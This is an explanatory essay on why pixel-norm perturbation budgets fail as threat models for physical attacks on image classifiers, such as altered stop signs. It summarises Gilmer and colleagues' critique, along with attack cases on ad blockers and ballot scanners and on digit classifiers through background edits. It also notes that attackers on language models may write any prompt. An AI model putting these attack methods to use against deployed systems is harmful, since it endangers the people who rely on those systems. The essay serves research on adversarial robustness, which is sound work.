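# Why pixel-norm perturbation budgets fail as threat models for physical-world attacks

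## Pixel-norm budgets, threat models and physical attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-studied cases, an attacker alters a photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same stop sign, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list) returns a different label. Researchers have written thousands of papers on such attacks and on defences against them. In most of the defence papers, the attacker may change the image only by a small amount, measured as the distance between the original and altered lists of pixel values. This limit is called the pixel-norm budget and is usually written as ε.

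A pixel-norm budget makes experiments easy to run and compare, but critics object that it doesn't describe how anyone would attack a car's camera. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign has no access to individual pixels and will change the sign's appearance with stickers, paint or light.

### Measuring a change to an image

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has one number for brightness in a greyscale image and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue, so a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of 3hw numbers. Files commonly store each number as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness), and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The attacker's change is a list of the same length, δ, which holds the amount added to or subtracted from each value.

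A norm turns that list into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the field treats it as one.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

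Suppose a greyscale image has three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and an attacker changes it to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. Two pixels differ, so the L0 size of the perturbation is 2. Its L2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity size is 0.04. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, an L0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount, and an L2 limit allows either many faint changes or a few stronger ones.

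All the images within distance ε of a given image x make up the ε-ball around x. The attacker's problem is to find the worst image in it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve this exactly for networks of useful size. In practice, researchers change the image in small steps that increase the loss, and move it back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. This method is called projected gradient descent. The model is vulnerable at x if the search finds a misclassified image, and may still be vulnerable if it doesn't, because a better search might find one.

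*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defended classifiers that uses the customary values of ε. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs are 32 pixels square, these are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger, the value is 4/255 in L-infinity. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change independently by up to eight grey levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The three-pixel change above exceeds this budget, because 0.04 is about ten levels.

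The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. For CIFAR images, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows some changes that an L∞ budget of eight levels forbids, and vice versa. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by about 127 levels, half the full range, if the rest of the image stays the same. Changing all 3,072 values by eight levels each stays within the L∞ budget but has an L2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget.

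*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of eight levels is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. Software may detect patterns that a person would miss, but this result still weakens the case for treating any perturbation inside the budget as stealthy.

### Where the budget came from

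Small perturbations entered the literature as a puzzle about neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They found one for every network and image they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In their experiments with handwritten digits, about half the images were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while designed changes about a sixteenth as strong caused an error every time. Counting the new labels as errors relied on the modest assumption that a tiny change to a picture does not normally alter what it shows. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that this work was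 not motivated by security.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) limited the size of the change in advance and measured how often a model fails within that limit. They first justified the limit by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. This reasoning leads to the L-infinity norm, which limits the change to each value separately. Their best-known example used a limit (ε) of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

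For handwritten digits, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" sets ε at 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. A change that large is plainly visible, so limited pixel precision cannot justify it. The paper's justification is that each pixel in these images roughly encodes ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The budget here serves to keep the correct label unchanged. If every image within the budget has the same correct label as the original, an experimenter can reuse that label and score the model automatically, without having a person check each attacked image.

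Goodfellow (2018) calls this a "toy game" in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, though the 2014 paper does not describe it that way. He argues that ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, since the aim is to test the model on as much of the space of images as possible using labels copied from the original images. He calls the belief that perturbations are meant to be imperceptible a common misconception. He also uses digit images to explain why he prefers L-infinity. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel of a 4 leaves it a 4 but moves it 4.8 in L2, further than the 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 he found. An L2 ball wide enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a 9, which would be wrongly labelled as a 4. In L-infinity, the closest digits from different classes are 0.76 apart, well above the noise limit of 0.3.

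The ball began as a device for labelling test images, but other papers also used it to describe the adversary, and the critics object to this second use. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no metric is perfect but treated these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, and they cited self-driving cars among the reasons to study attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the set of allowed changes as a formal statement of the adversary's power. It chose the L-infinity ball as a notion of perceptual similarity and called richer notions an important direction for later work.

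### What a threat model states

In security research, the description of an opponent is called a threat model. It states the attacker's goal, knowledge and action space.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters (the white-box setting) to the black-box setting, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. The action space is the set of inputs that the attacker is able and willing to produce. It depends partly on the starting point, because some attackers must alter a given image or object, while others can choose one or build an input from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces, ranging from changes that no observer could detect to inputs without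 any constraint.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who may do anything can replace the picture altogether. The paper also points out that authors often assume, without saying so, that the attacker edits the model's input directly.

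The usual norm-budget threat model assumes an attacker who wants to cause an error, knows everything about the target model, receives a random image from the test set, and may submit any image in the ε-ball around it. The assumption of full knowledge is deliberately generous, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. However, the set of allowed actions is a poor match for what an attacker can do on a road.

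### From road sign to pixels

The budget ε applies to the numbers that a car's classifier receives, which are produced at the end of a long chain of steps. Light from the sun, a street lamp or the car's headlights falls on the sign, which reflects part of it. The reflected light travels through the air, perhaps through rain or haze, and a lens focuses it with some blur onto a sensor. The sensor measures the light that reaches each of its cells during the exposure, and adds noise. Software turns these readings into a picture by filling in missing colour values, correcting the colour balance, adjusting contrast, suppressing noise and possibly compressing the result. The perception system may then crop the region around the sign and rescale it to the size the classifier expects.

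A physical-world attack changes an object, its surroundings or its lighting, and reaches the model only through the camera. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) define the physical attacker similarly in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks. Their attacker controls the environment and the objects in it, but not the sensors or the data pipeline.

This position makes the attacker's task much harder. The brightness of a patch in the image depends on both the light falling on it and the surface's reflectance, so the same sticker produces a different δ at noon than at dusk. When the car is twice as far away, the sign covers about a quarter as many pixels, and fine detail merges. A single physical change therefore becomes a different pixel change in every frame. Guesmi and colleagues list lighting, distance, spatial deformation and camera limitations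 among the reasons why physical attacks are harder than digital ones.

But a physical attacker can change pixels by more than the eight grey levels that the norm budget allows. A strip of black tape on white paint can shift the pixels it covers by a hundred levels or more, and applying it takes no special skill.

Many experiments combine elements of the digital and physical settings. Researchers draw a sticker onto a stored photograph and feed the result to the model. This is a physically realizable attack, a digital simulation of a change that someone could make in the world. The changes available to the attacker are more realistic, but the simulation omits most of the effects of lighting, lens and sensor.

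### Defences built on the ball

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs generated during training. Mądry and colleagues express it as a contest between two optimisations, in which the attacker picks the δ in the ball that raises the loss most and the trainer picks the parameters θ that make this worst loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

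A certificate is a proof that the model's output is the same for every input in a specified set around a given input. If that set is an ε-ball, its radius is called the certified radius.

The usual score for either kind of defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change in the ball. Attacks can only establish an upper bound on this share, and certificates a lower bound. In a 2021 snapshot of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, the leading model labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and at most 66.56% under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count robustness to norm-bounded changes among the field's "toy" problems and call it still largely unsolved.

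### The argument against the budget

Leading users of norm budgets do not claim that the norm ball accurately describes a real attacker. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited, and both Croce and colleagues and Rando and colleagues describe robustness within it as necessary but not sufficient. They defend using it because the problem is precise enough to support steady work, and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Critics object to more than the insufficiency of this robustness.

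1. A threat model for physical attacks must contain the changes that physical attackers can make.
2. The ε-ball leaves out most of those changes, since a sticker, a shadow or a new camera angle can move many pixels far beyond ε.
3. The ball contains a great many changes that no physical attacker can make, because they require control over individual pixel values at the end of the chain.
4. Pixel distance does not track what people notice, so the ball does not describe an attacker who merely wants to stay unseen either.
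5. Robustness over the ε-ball therefore gives little assurance against physical attacks.

Including physically impossible changes in the norm ball is a problem only if resisting them does some harm, such as lowering accuracy on ordinary images, because the extra resistance doesn't make a model less safe. The mismatch with human perception matters only as far as attackers on the road need to escape notice. The listed premises also don't establish the conclusion, because a model trained or certified on the ball might resist stickers and shadows too, even though the ball contains neither. Only testing such models against physical changes can rule that out.

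## The "rules of the game" critique

In 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues from Google Brain and Princeton argued against the budget by asking who would attack a real system this way. One of them was Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had introduced the fixed limit ε. They often had to infer a defence paper's rules from its experiments because the text didn't state them, and they found the same rules in well over fifty papers. These rules were the usual norm-budget threat model, in which the attacker starts from a random image and can change it by at most ε. Hardly any of the papers discussed at length who would attack under these rules.

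The criticism applies only to papers that present robustness within the ball as a gain in security. The five researchers did not object to work that uses small perturbations to study how networks generalise, or to earlier security research on spam and malware that described attackers more realistically.

They argue that a defence improves security only if it stops something a real attacker could and would want to do. The standard rules fit an attacker who must start from an image someone else picked and make no visible change to it, and the researchers could find no real system that faces such an attacker. In the stories that defence papers tell, such as the altered stop sign, the attackers have easier ways to get what they want. An attacker can also exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, which many defences make more frequent. They conclude that greater robustness within the ball has no clear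 relation to security.

Gilmer and colleagues think pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, but they hold that the security case for the standard rules would be weak even if pixel distance matched human vision perfectly.

### Five action spaces

The five action spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what a person may notice afterwards. In the tightest, called indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that a person comparing it with the original could not detect.

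A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given input, but the change can be obvious as long as it preserves the content. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match while an automated system searches for copies of the broadcast. The stream must still show that match, but the pirate can crop it oddly, add a wide border or film it off a television screen. Pirates already use such tricks, and viewers will tolerate them because they also want the stream to stay up.

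With a non-suspicious input, the attacker may build something from scratch, provided that a person would take it for an ordinary input. Suppose a site has banned a group of people, cameras compare every visitor's face with photographs of the group, and guards watch for strange behaviour. Because the guards don't know the banned faces, a disguise can differ from the wearer's own face by any amount, as long as it passes for a real and mostly uncovered face.

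A content-constrained input must carry some payload but needn't resemble any earlier input or look innocent. Spam email, for example, has to deliver its advertisement, and spammers draw images from scratch to get it past the filters. Finally, an attacker may face no constraint on the input at all. A thief unlocking a stolen phone through its face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, because nobody else is watching.

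How much a visible change hurts the attacker depends on who is present, which a pixel norm doesn't measure. The boxing fans are on the attacker's side, the guards are not, and the thief is alone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers would have to use indistinguishable perturbations, and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it helps them deny what they did or keep using an attack for longer. But if a defence stops only invisible changes, attackers can still make a visible change or start from a different input.

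This claim rests on an unsuccessful search for examples, so one good example would overturn it. The researchers describe their scenarios as sketches, made without full knowledge of the systems involved.

### The stop sign

Road signs are perhaps the most common motivation in the papers the critique reviews. In the usual story, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, a self-driving car fails to recognise it, and the car drives into the junction and crashes. This story justifies the standard rules only if the attacker has to be subtle, has no easier way to cause the crash, and can count on the car to fail once it misreads the sign.

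Gilmer and colleagues first reject the need for subtlety. Someone who wants to cause a crash can make almost any change to a stop sign or its surroundings, including adding stickers or scratches. The altered stop signs that Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues tested in 2017 were far from subtle. They fit the standard rules only under an L0 norm with a generous limit on the number of altered pixels.

Even those signs took far more effort than the alternatives. An attacker could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. A carefully designed pattern requires expertise in machine learning and may not work on the model in the car. A sign lying on the ground defeats every model, in any light and from any angle, and signs already get knocked down. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an independent commentary, adds the option of hanging a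 fake branch in front of the sign.

Even an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has a crude way to get it. A bag over a stop sign can't make a car read a speed limit, but a picture of a speed-limit sign can. The story is easier to defend if the attacker wants only automated cars to fail, week after week. Human drivers will notice a missing sign and somebody will report it, so this attacker has a reason to be discreet and needs a sign that looks worn or vandalised in the usual way. That constraint defines the non-suspicious action space, which permits changes far outside any customary ε-ball.

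The attack scenario also makes the doubtful assumption that a car's safety depends on reading every sign correctly. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Sign detectors also make mistakes on ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers must build cars that stay safe when the detector is wrong or the sign is gone. They therefore see no obvious appeal in a classifier that resists invisible changes but misreads more unaltered signs. Their conclusion is a requirement for designers, and it doesn't establish that any given car meets it.

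Other scenarios from the defence papers fail for the related reason that a person checks the model's output, so an attacker does better with a deception that fools both. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but the misreading only sends the photograph to a human reviewer, while covering the plate in mud defeats the reviewer too. Patterned glasses may fool face recognition at a checkpoint, but a good disguise also fools the guard. If software reads a cheque as a larger sum, a bank teller will notice the error when comparing the cheque with the recorded amount.

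### The test-set attack

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test-set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. The standard rules allow this, because an unaltered image is at distance zero from itself and so lies within every ε-ball around it. The attack works against any model whose test error is above zero. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven defence papers whose methods raised test error, which made the models easier to attack in this way.

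The CIFAR-10 classifier that led the RobustBench ranking in 2021 mislabelled 7.77% of unaltered images. An attacker who can keep submitting fresh images therefore has a better than even chance of finding an error within nine tries. Against an undefended model with an ordinary error rate of 5%, the same attacker would need fourteen tries for a better than even chance. The defence makes this attack slightly easier, and neither number is high enough to deter an attacker.

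The defence is, however, worth its extra errors on ordinary images when an attacker gets only one attempt, with an image that somebody else has chosen. Attacks within the budget made the 2021 model fail on at least a third of the test images, while an undefended model would fail on nearly all of them. The test-set attack is therefore most damaging to norm-budget defences where attackers can choose their inputs and try repeatedly, as when uploading pictures to a website.

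People without training in machine learning do this for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, have posted pictures that fooled it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced several, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund dressed as a hot dog. Slightly changing the images makes it even faster to find errors. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* cites an experiment in which choosing the worst of ten random shifts and rotations for each image reduced accuracy by 26% on handwritten digits, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet.

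Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier mathematical result that links ordinary errors to small perturbations. For one artificial, high-dimensional dataset, even a tiny rate of ordinary error implies that most inputs lie close to a misclassified one. An adversary could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one input in a hundred million. Networks trained on this dataset already had nearly the best L2 robustness that their error rate allowed, so a defence could improve robustness only by reducing ordinary errors. Nobody had proved such a tight bound for real photographs.

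Nobody can show a passing car thousands of pictures. But a defence that raises the rate of ordinary errors makes the car misread more signs whether or not anyone attacks it, and anyone assessing the car's safety must count those errors too.

### Changing only the background

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a good norm-budget defence holds up against a less restricted attacker. They used the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model was built to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit.

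The test imitated someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person on social media and wants to get them past an automatic filter. The pictures must still show that person, and nothing else about them matters. In the digit version, a reader must still recognise the original digit. The experimenters defined the foreground as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two steps of one, counting steps along rows and columns. Their attack could change all other pixels by any amount, and it reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

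A second attack required no knowledge of the model or its training data. It drew a line at a random angle across the digit, queried the model, and tried another line if the classification was correct. The model made an error after a median of six queries.

A larger budget would not solve this problem. The altered digits lay so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, which have different correct labels. This happens because the set of images that a reader would call a 4 is not shaped like a ball around one particular 4.

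The result is weaker evidence about the defence's value. Its designers had promised robustness only to L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and Gilmer and colleagues expected it to fail. They reported no figures for an undefended model under the same two attacks, so a reader can't tell whether training on perturbations within that limit had helped a little, made no difference or done harm. Later experiments on stickers and other physical changes address that question more directly.

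### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about ordinary errors, and the paper gives his view its own subsection. The other four suggest that, intuitively, a classifier that is wrong over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that volume rarely matters in security. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether they recur, and whether different models share them, since an attack prepared on one model can then be used on another.

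His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss. The method produces only one altered image for each original, so its outputs together occupy no volume. Yet most undefended models misclassify these images with very high probability. An attacker can therefore rely on the method to cause an error instead of having to search for an ordinary one.

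Goodfellow also objects to treating the usual test set as a picture of the world in which a model will work. Assuming that no attacker ever appears is probably too optimistic, and assuming that every input comes from an attacker is too pessimistic. A designer should estimate the mixture. Suppose that a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, and that a fraction p of all inputs comes from attackers. The defended model makes fewer errors overall when

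p > c / (c + g)

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a comparison from a paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One defended model beat the undefended model only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers who followed the standard rules, because its accuracy gain under attack was about thirteen times its loss on ordinary images. A second defended model was not the best choice at any value of p, although it was more accurate than the first on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one. The attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one might have reduced the first model's gain and raised its threshold.

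Attackers are unlikely to tamper with 7% of the stop signs a car passes. But the formula counts all errors equally, and an attacker will try to cause the harmful ones. If an error under attack did a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold would drop from 7.1% to less than 0.1%. Goodfellow's approach can therefore justify a defence against rare attacks, as long as g measures the gain against the attacks that occur. If people attack signs with paint and stickers, a gain measured on small pixel changes belongs in the formula only if it carries over to those attacks. If nothing carries over, g is zero and no value of p justifies the loss of accuracy.

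His criteria also favour a different kind of study for road signs. An attacker at a junction wants an error that recurs for every passing car, at different distances and in different weather. An ordinary misreading may vanish when the car is a metre closer. An error within the ε-ball is also hard to use, because the attacker can't set individual pixel values. Covering the sign is easy and causes an error every time.

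In a footnote, Goodfellow defends small-norm work as basic research. If it reveals how deep networks fail or how to improve them, it may later help with the realistic threats that the paper describes. A year later, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, listed two reasons besides security to study robustness. One is to learn how an algorithm behaves in the worst case. The other is to measure progress towards human abilities, since small perturbations that defeat a highly accurate model barely affect people. Neither reason requires a plausible attacker. Goodfellow's co-authors on the earlier paper also accept small-norm work as basic research, and recommend that researchers present such defences as contributions to machine learning and drop the claim about security. The main remaining dispute is how much an ordinary error should count against a defence.

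### Later cases that require stealth

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a realistic case for the standard rules might be found, and within months another group claimed to have found one. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. Responding directly to the critique, they called ad blocking a perfect example of a setting where the threat model it rejected is appropriate. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download it and inspect the model. An advertising network has to get a particular ad past the blocker and can't search for one that the blocker happens to miss. The user shouldn't notice any changes. By altering ads, the logos that disclose them, or other page content, the researchers misled all seven visual detectors they tested, with success rates of 100%.

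This is a good answer on two points, because the attacker has a fixed starting point and can really control the pixels. It's weaker on indistinguishability, because users see only the altered ad and have no clean copy to compare it with. An odd texture or border wouldn't give the attack away if it looked like part of the design. The attacker needs the ad to keep its content and look normal, and small perturbations are a convenient way to do both.

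Paper ballots come closer. American voters commonly mark a ballot by filling in a small oval, called a bubble, and a scanner detects which bubbles are full. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if scanners used machine-learning classifiers and an attacker had compromised the company that prints the ballots. The attacker adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the classifier reads it as full. The bubble must still look empty to the voter marking the ballot, who can compare it with other empty bubbles on the same page. The researchers limit the change with an L-infinity budget.

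Such an attack could change the result of an election even with a low success rate. Mahmood and colleagues work through a two-candidate race with 100,000 ballots, of which 45,000 are for the leader, 43,000 for the rival and 12,000 blank. Every ballot carries the pattern, which fools the scanner one time in ten. The rival gains 1,200 votes from blank ballots. The scanner also detects two marks on 4,500 of the leader's ballots and returns them. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses 1,350 votes and the rival wins by 550. In this case, the attack would succeed against a classifier with 90% robust accuracy, an excellent score in the research literature.

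Printing and scanning greatly weakened the pattern. With ordinary office equipment, the attack still fooled the most vulnerable model, a simple linear classifier, about 99% of the time, but imperceptible patterns had no success against the more resilient models. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, then printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles, using several norms. Attacks limited in L2 and L-infinity worked best on the digital images, but on paper the best were L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), depending on the model. So even where an attacker must be stealthy, results for one norm on digital images are a poor guide to which attacks will work after printing.

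The size of the change a voter would overlook does not determine how well an attack works. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers without access to the models' parameters. They set the imperceptible L-infinity limit for ballot bubbles at sixteen grey levels, twice the customary budget for CIFAR images. In digital tests on one of these classifiers, three L-infinity attacks that queried the model directly cut its accuracy to about half, while the L2 and L0 attacks had no effect at their own imperceptible limits. The gap between digital and printed results was even wider than in the earlier work with full access to the models.

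The claim that no compelling case exists is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, though ballots don't quite refute it. Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real system, but Acharya and colleagues say machine learning has been proposed for American elections and not yet fully integrated into them. Kamal and colleagues also require only that a voter who inspects the ballot wouldn't think someone had filled it in or tampered with it. A faint flaw that looks like poor printing would meet that condition and so count as non-suspicious.

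Neither case justifies a pixel-norm budget for stop-sign attacks. The ballot attacker starts from a digital file and works on flat paper, which a scanner reads at a fixed distance under its own lamp. The voter looks closely at the altered ballot and can ask for another one. Drivers pass a sign in seconds, with no clean copy to compare it to, and few would stop using the road because of a sticker.

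There is also little sign that attackers outside research use carefully optimised perturbations. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, in a study with industry, could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. In some, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and in others academics had carried it out without malice. This evidence fits the view that attackers take the easiest route, but it can't show that optimised attacks never happen, because victims may not notice an attack or may choose not to report it.

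### Research practice by 2026

Gilmer and colleagues wanted papers that claim to improve security to describe a realistic attacker, preferably one seen attacking a real system. These papers should also consider protection outside the classifier, such as the depth sensor that makes it harder to unlock a phone with a photograph. Other papers should give a non-security reason for studying small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues also wanted tests on kinds of change absent from the model's training, because measurements of worst-case robustness had proved unreliable. Eighteen published defences had turned out to be less robust than their papers claimed.

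Much of the field has since moved to language models, where norm budgets play almost no part. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers needed the budget to keep the correct label fixed, but a language model should never produce certain harmful text, whatever the prompt, so an attacker may write anything. This gives attackers in language-model research about as much freedom as real attackers have.

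Rando and colleagues doubt that this has led to progress. Researchers have no agreed test for harmful output, people still find better attacks than automated searches do, and companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. They want some researchers to return to narrow, well-defined problems like those that norm budgets provided. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that robustness researchers have mainly sought lasting insight into neural networks and have been less concerned with protecting real systems right away. Rando and colleagues also ask researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security problem or seeking scientific understanding, which is nearly the choice that the 2018 critique proposed.

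Work on image classifiers has changed less. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by a norm ball around an input. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) runs its experiments in L-infinity, though it concedes that attackers seldom have full access to the models in real systems. More papers now state the ball's limits openly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, calls the ball a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a short commentary on the 2018 paper, plausibly suggests that the ball survives because it takes one line to define and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about roads, ballots or any other place where a model might face an attacker.

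## Pixel distance and what people notice

Critics of the budget say that pixel distance does not track what people notice. That claim combines three questions: does pixel distance track visibility (whether a person comparing two pictures can tell them apart), does visibility track suspicion (whether someone who sees the altered object thinks anything is wrong with it), and does visibility or suspicion limit an attacker on the road? The answers can differ. Drivers may see a sticker on a sign from far away and suspect nothing, and an attacker who will be gone within the hour may not care whether they become suspicious.

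### Four changes to one photograph

A colour photograph of a road sign, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, holds 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If an alteration changes n of these values by the same amount a, its L-infinity size is a and its L2 size is a√n. These formulas give the sizes of the four changes below.

| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L-infinity | L2 | What a person would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
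| Noise moves every value up or down by 8/255 | 50,176 | 0.03 | 12.2 | Faint grain at most |
| A sticker covers 2% of the area and changes each value there by 0.5 | about 1,000 | 0.5 | 27.4 | A sticker |
| The picture shifts by one pixel, which alters 600 pixels along edges with a contrast of 0.8 | 600 | 0.8 | 33.9 | No difference |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 50,176 | 0.1 | 38.8 | A slightly lighter picture |

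The sticker is the only change a person would be sure to notice, but it isn't the largest under any of these norms. The brightening is largest under L2, the shift is largest under L-infinity, and the noise and the brightening tie for largest under L0.

Pixel norms predict danger no better than they predict what people notice. Images shift as a car moves and brighten as a cloud passes, and any usable sign classifier has to cope with both. Random noise at 8/255 seldom matters, but a designed pattern of the same size in all three norms defeats most undefended classifiers. A sticker, which anyone can apply, is a smaller change in L2 than the brightening.

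Enlarging the ball until it includes all four changes doesn't help. To include the sticker, an L-infinity ball needs a radius of 0.5, and a ball of that size around any picture also contains a uniform grey rectangle. No classifier can give that rectangle every sign's label at once. An L2 ball large enough to include the brightened picture also includes pictures in which 500 pixels have changed from white to black, a distance of √(500 × 3), or 38.7. If the crop shows a 30 km/h sign with digits about 80 pixels tall, two black bars of 10 by 25 pixels, 500 pixels in total, are roughly enough to close the open side of the 3 and make it an 8. A model that gave the same answer throughout that ball would read the resulting 80 sign as a 30.

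### Why equal distances look unequal

Image-processing researchers documented this problem before anyone reported adversarial examples for deep networks. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, examined the field's standard measure of how much a copy differs from its original. The mean squared error is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values, so copies of an image with equal error are also at equal L2 distance from it.

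Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways. Six versions had nearly the same mean squared error, between 306 and 313, which is a typical change of about 17.5 grey levels per pixel on a 0 to 255 scale. One version was lighter, another had more contrast, and the rest had noise, blur or heavy compression, so their quality differed dramatically. Shifting the whole picture slightly to the left or right caused a negligible loss of quality but raised the error to more than 870, putting the shifted picture about 1.7 times as far from the original in L2 distance as the blurred version. Wang and Bovik reported no viewer ratings for these images, so readers have to judge the quality by eye.

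The mismatch has four causes, which affect every Lp norm, including L-infinity. The first is that a norm does not depend on where pixels lie relative to one another. Wang and Bovik rearranged the pixels of a clean photograph and a noisy copy in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels had similar brightness. The distance between the two pictures stayed the same, but the noise became much more obvious. The second is that a norm does not depend on how the change relates to the original picture. The same error pattern looked mild when added to a photograph it resembled and severe when added to another.

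A norm also doesn't depend on whether each pixel gets lighter or darker. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel gives a lighter photograph, while randomly adding 20 to some pixels and subtracting 20 from others gives a very noisy one, yet both are the same distance from the original in every norm. Randomly reversing the direction of the changes in the table's brightened crop would therefore leave its L0, L2 and L-infinity distances the same but make the picture look badly degraded.

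Finally, a norm weights all pixels equally. In another of their photographs, evenly spread noise looked severe on a face and other smooth areas but was hardly visible in textured areas. Since a road sign is mostly flat paint, the same noise should be more visible on the sign than on a hedge behind it.

Wang and Bovik also explained that engineers still used a measure with such well-known faults because it is easy to compute, convenient for optimisation, and so widely reported that results are easy to compare. Norm budgets have survived for much the same reasons. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), an early paper on the subject, noted that the usual norms need not match perceived size, because people respond to the number of changed pixels as well as to the largest change. It described this as a technical point of little practical importance.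 That was reasonable in a study of why networks fail, but it is harder to defend when a norm is used to model an attacker.

### Pictures that look alike but lie far apart

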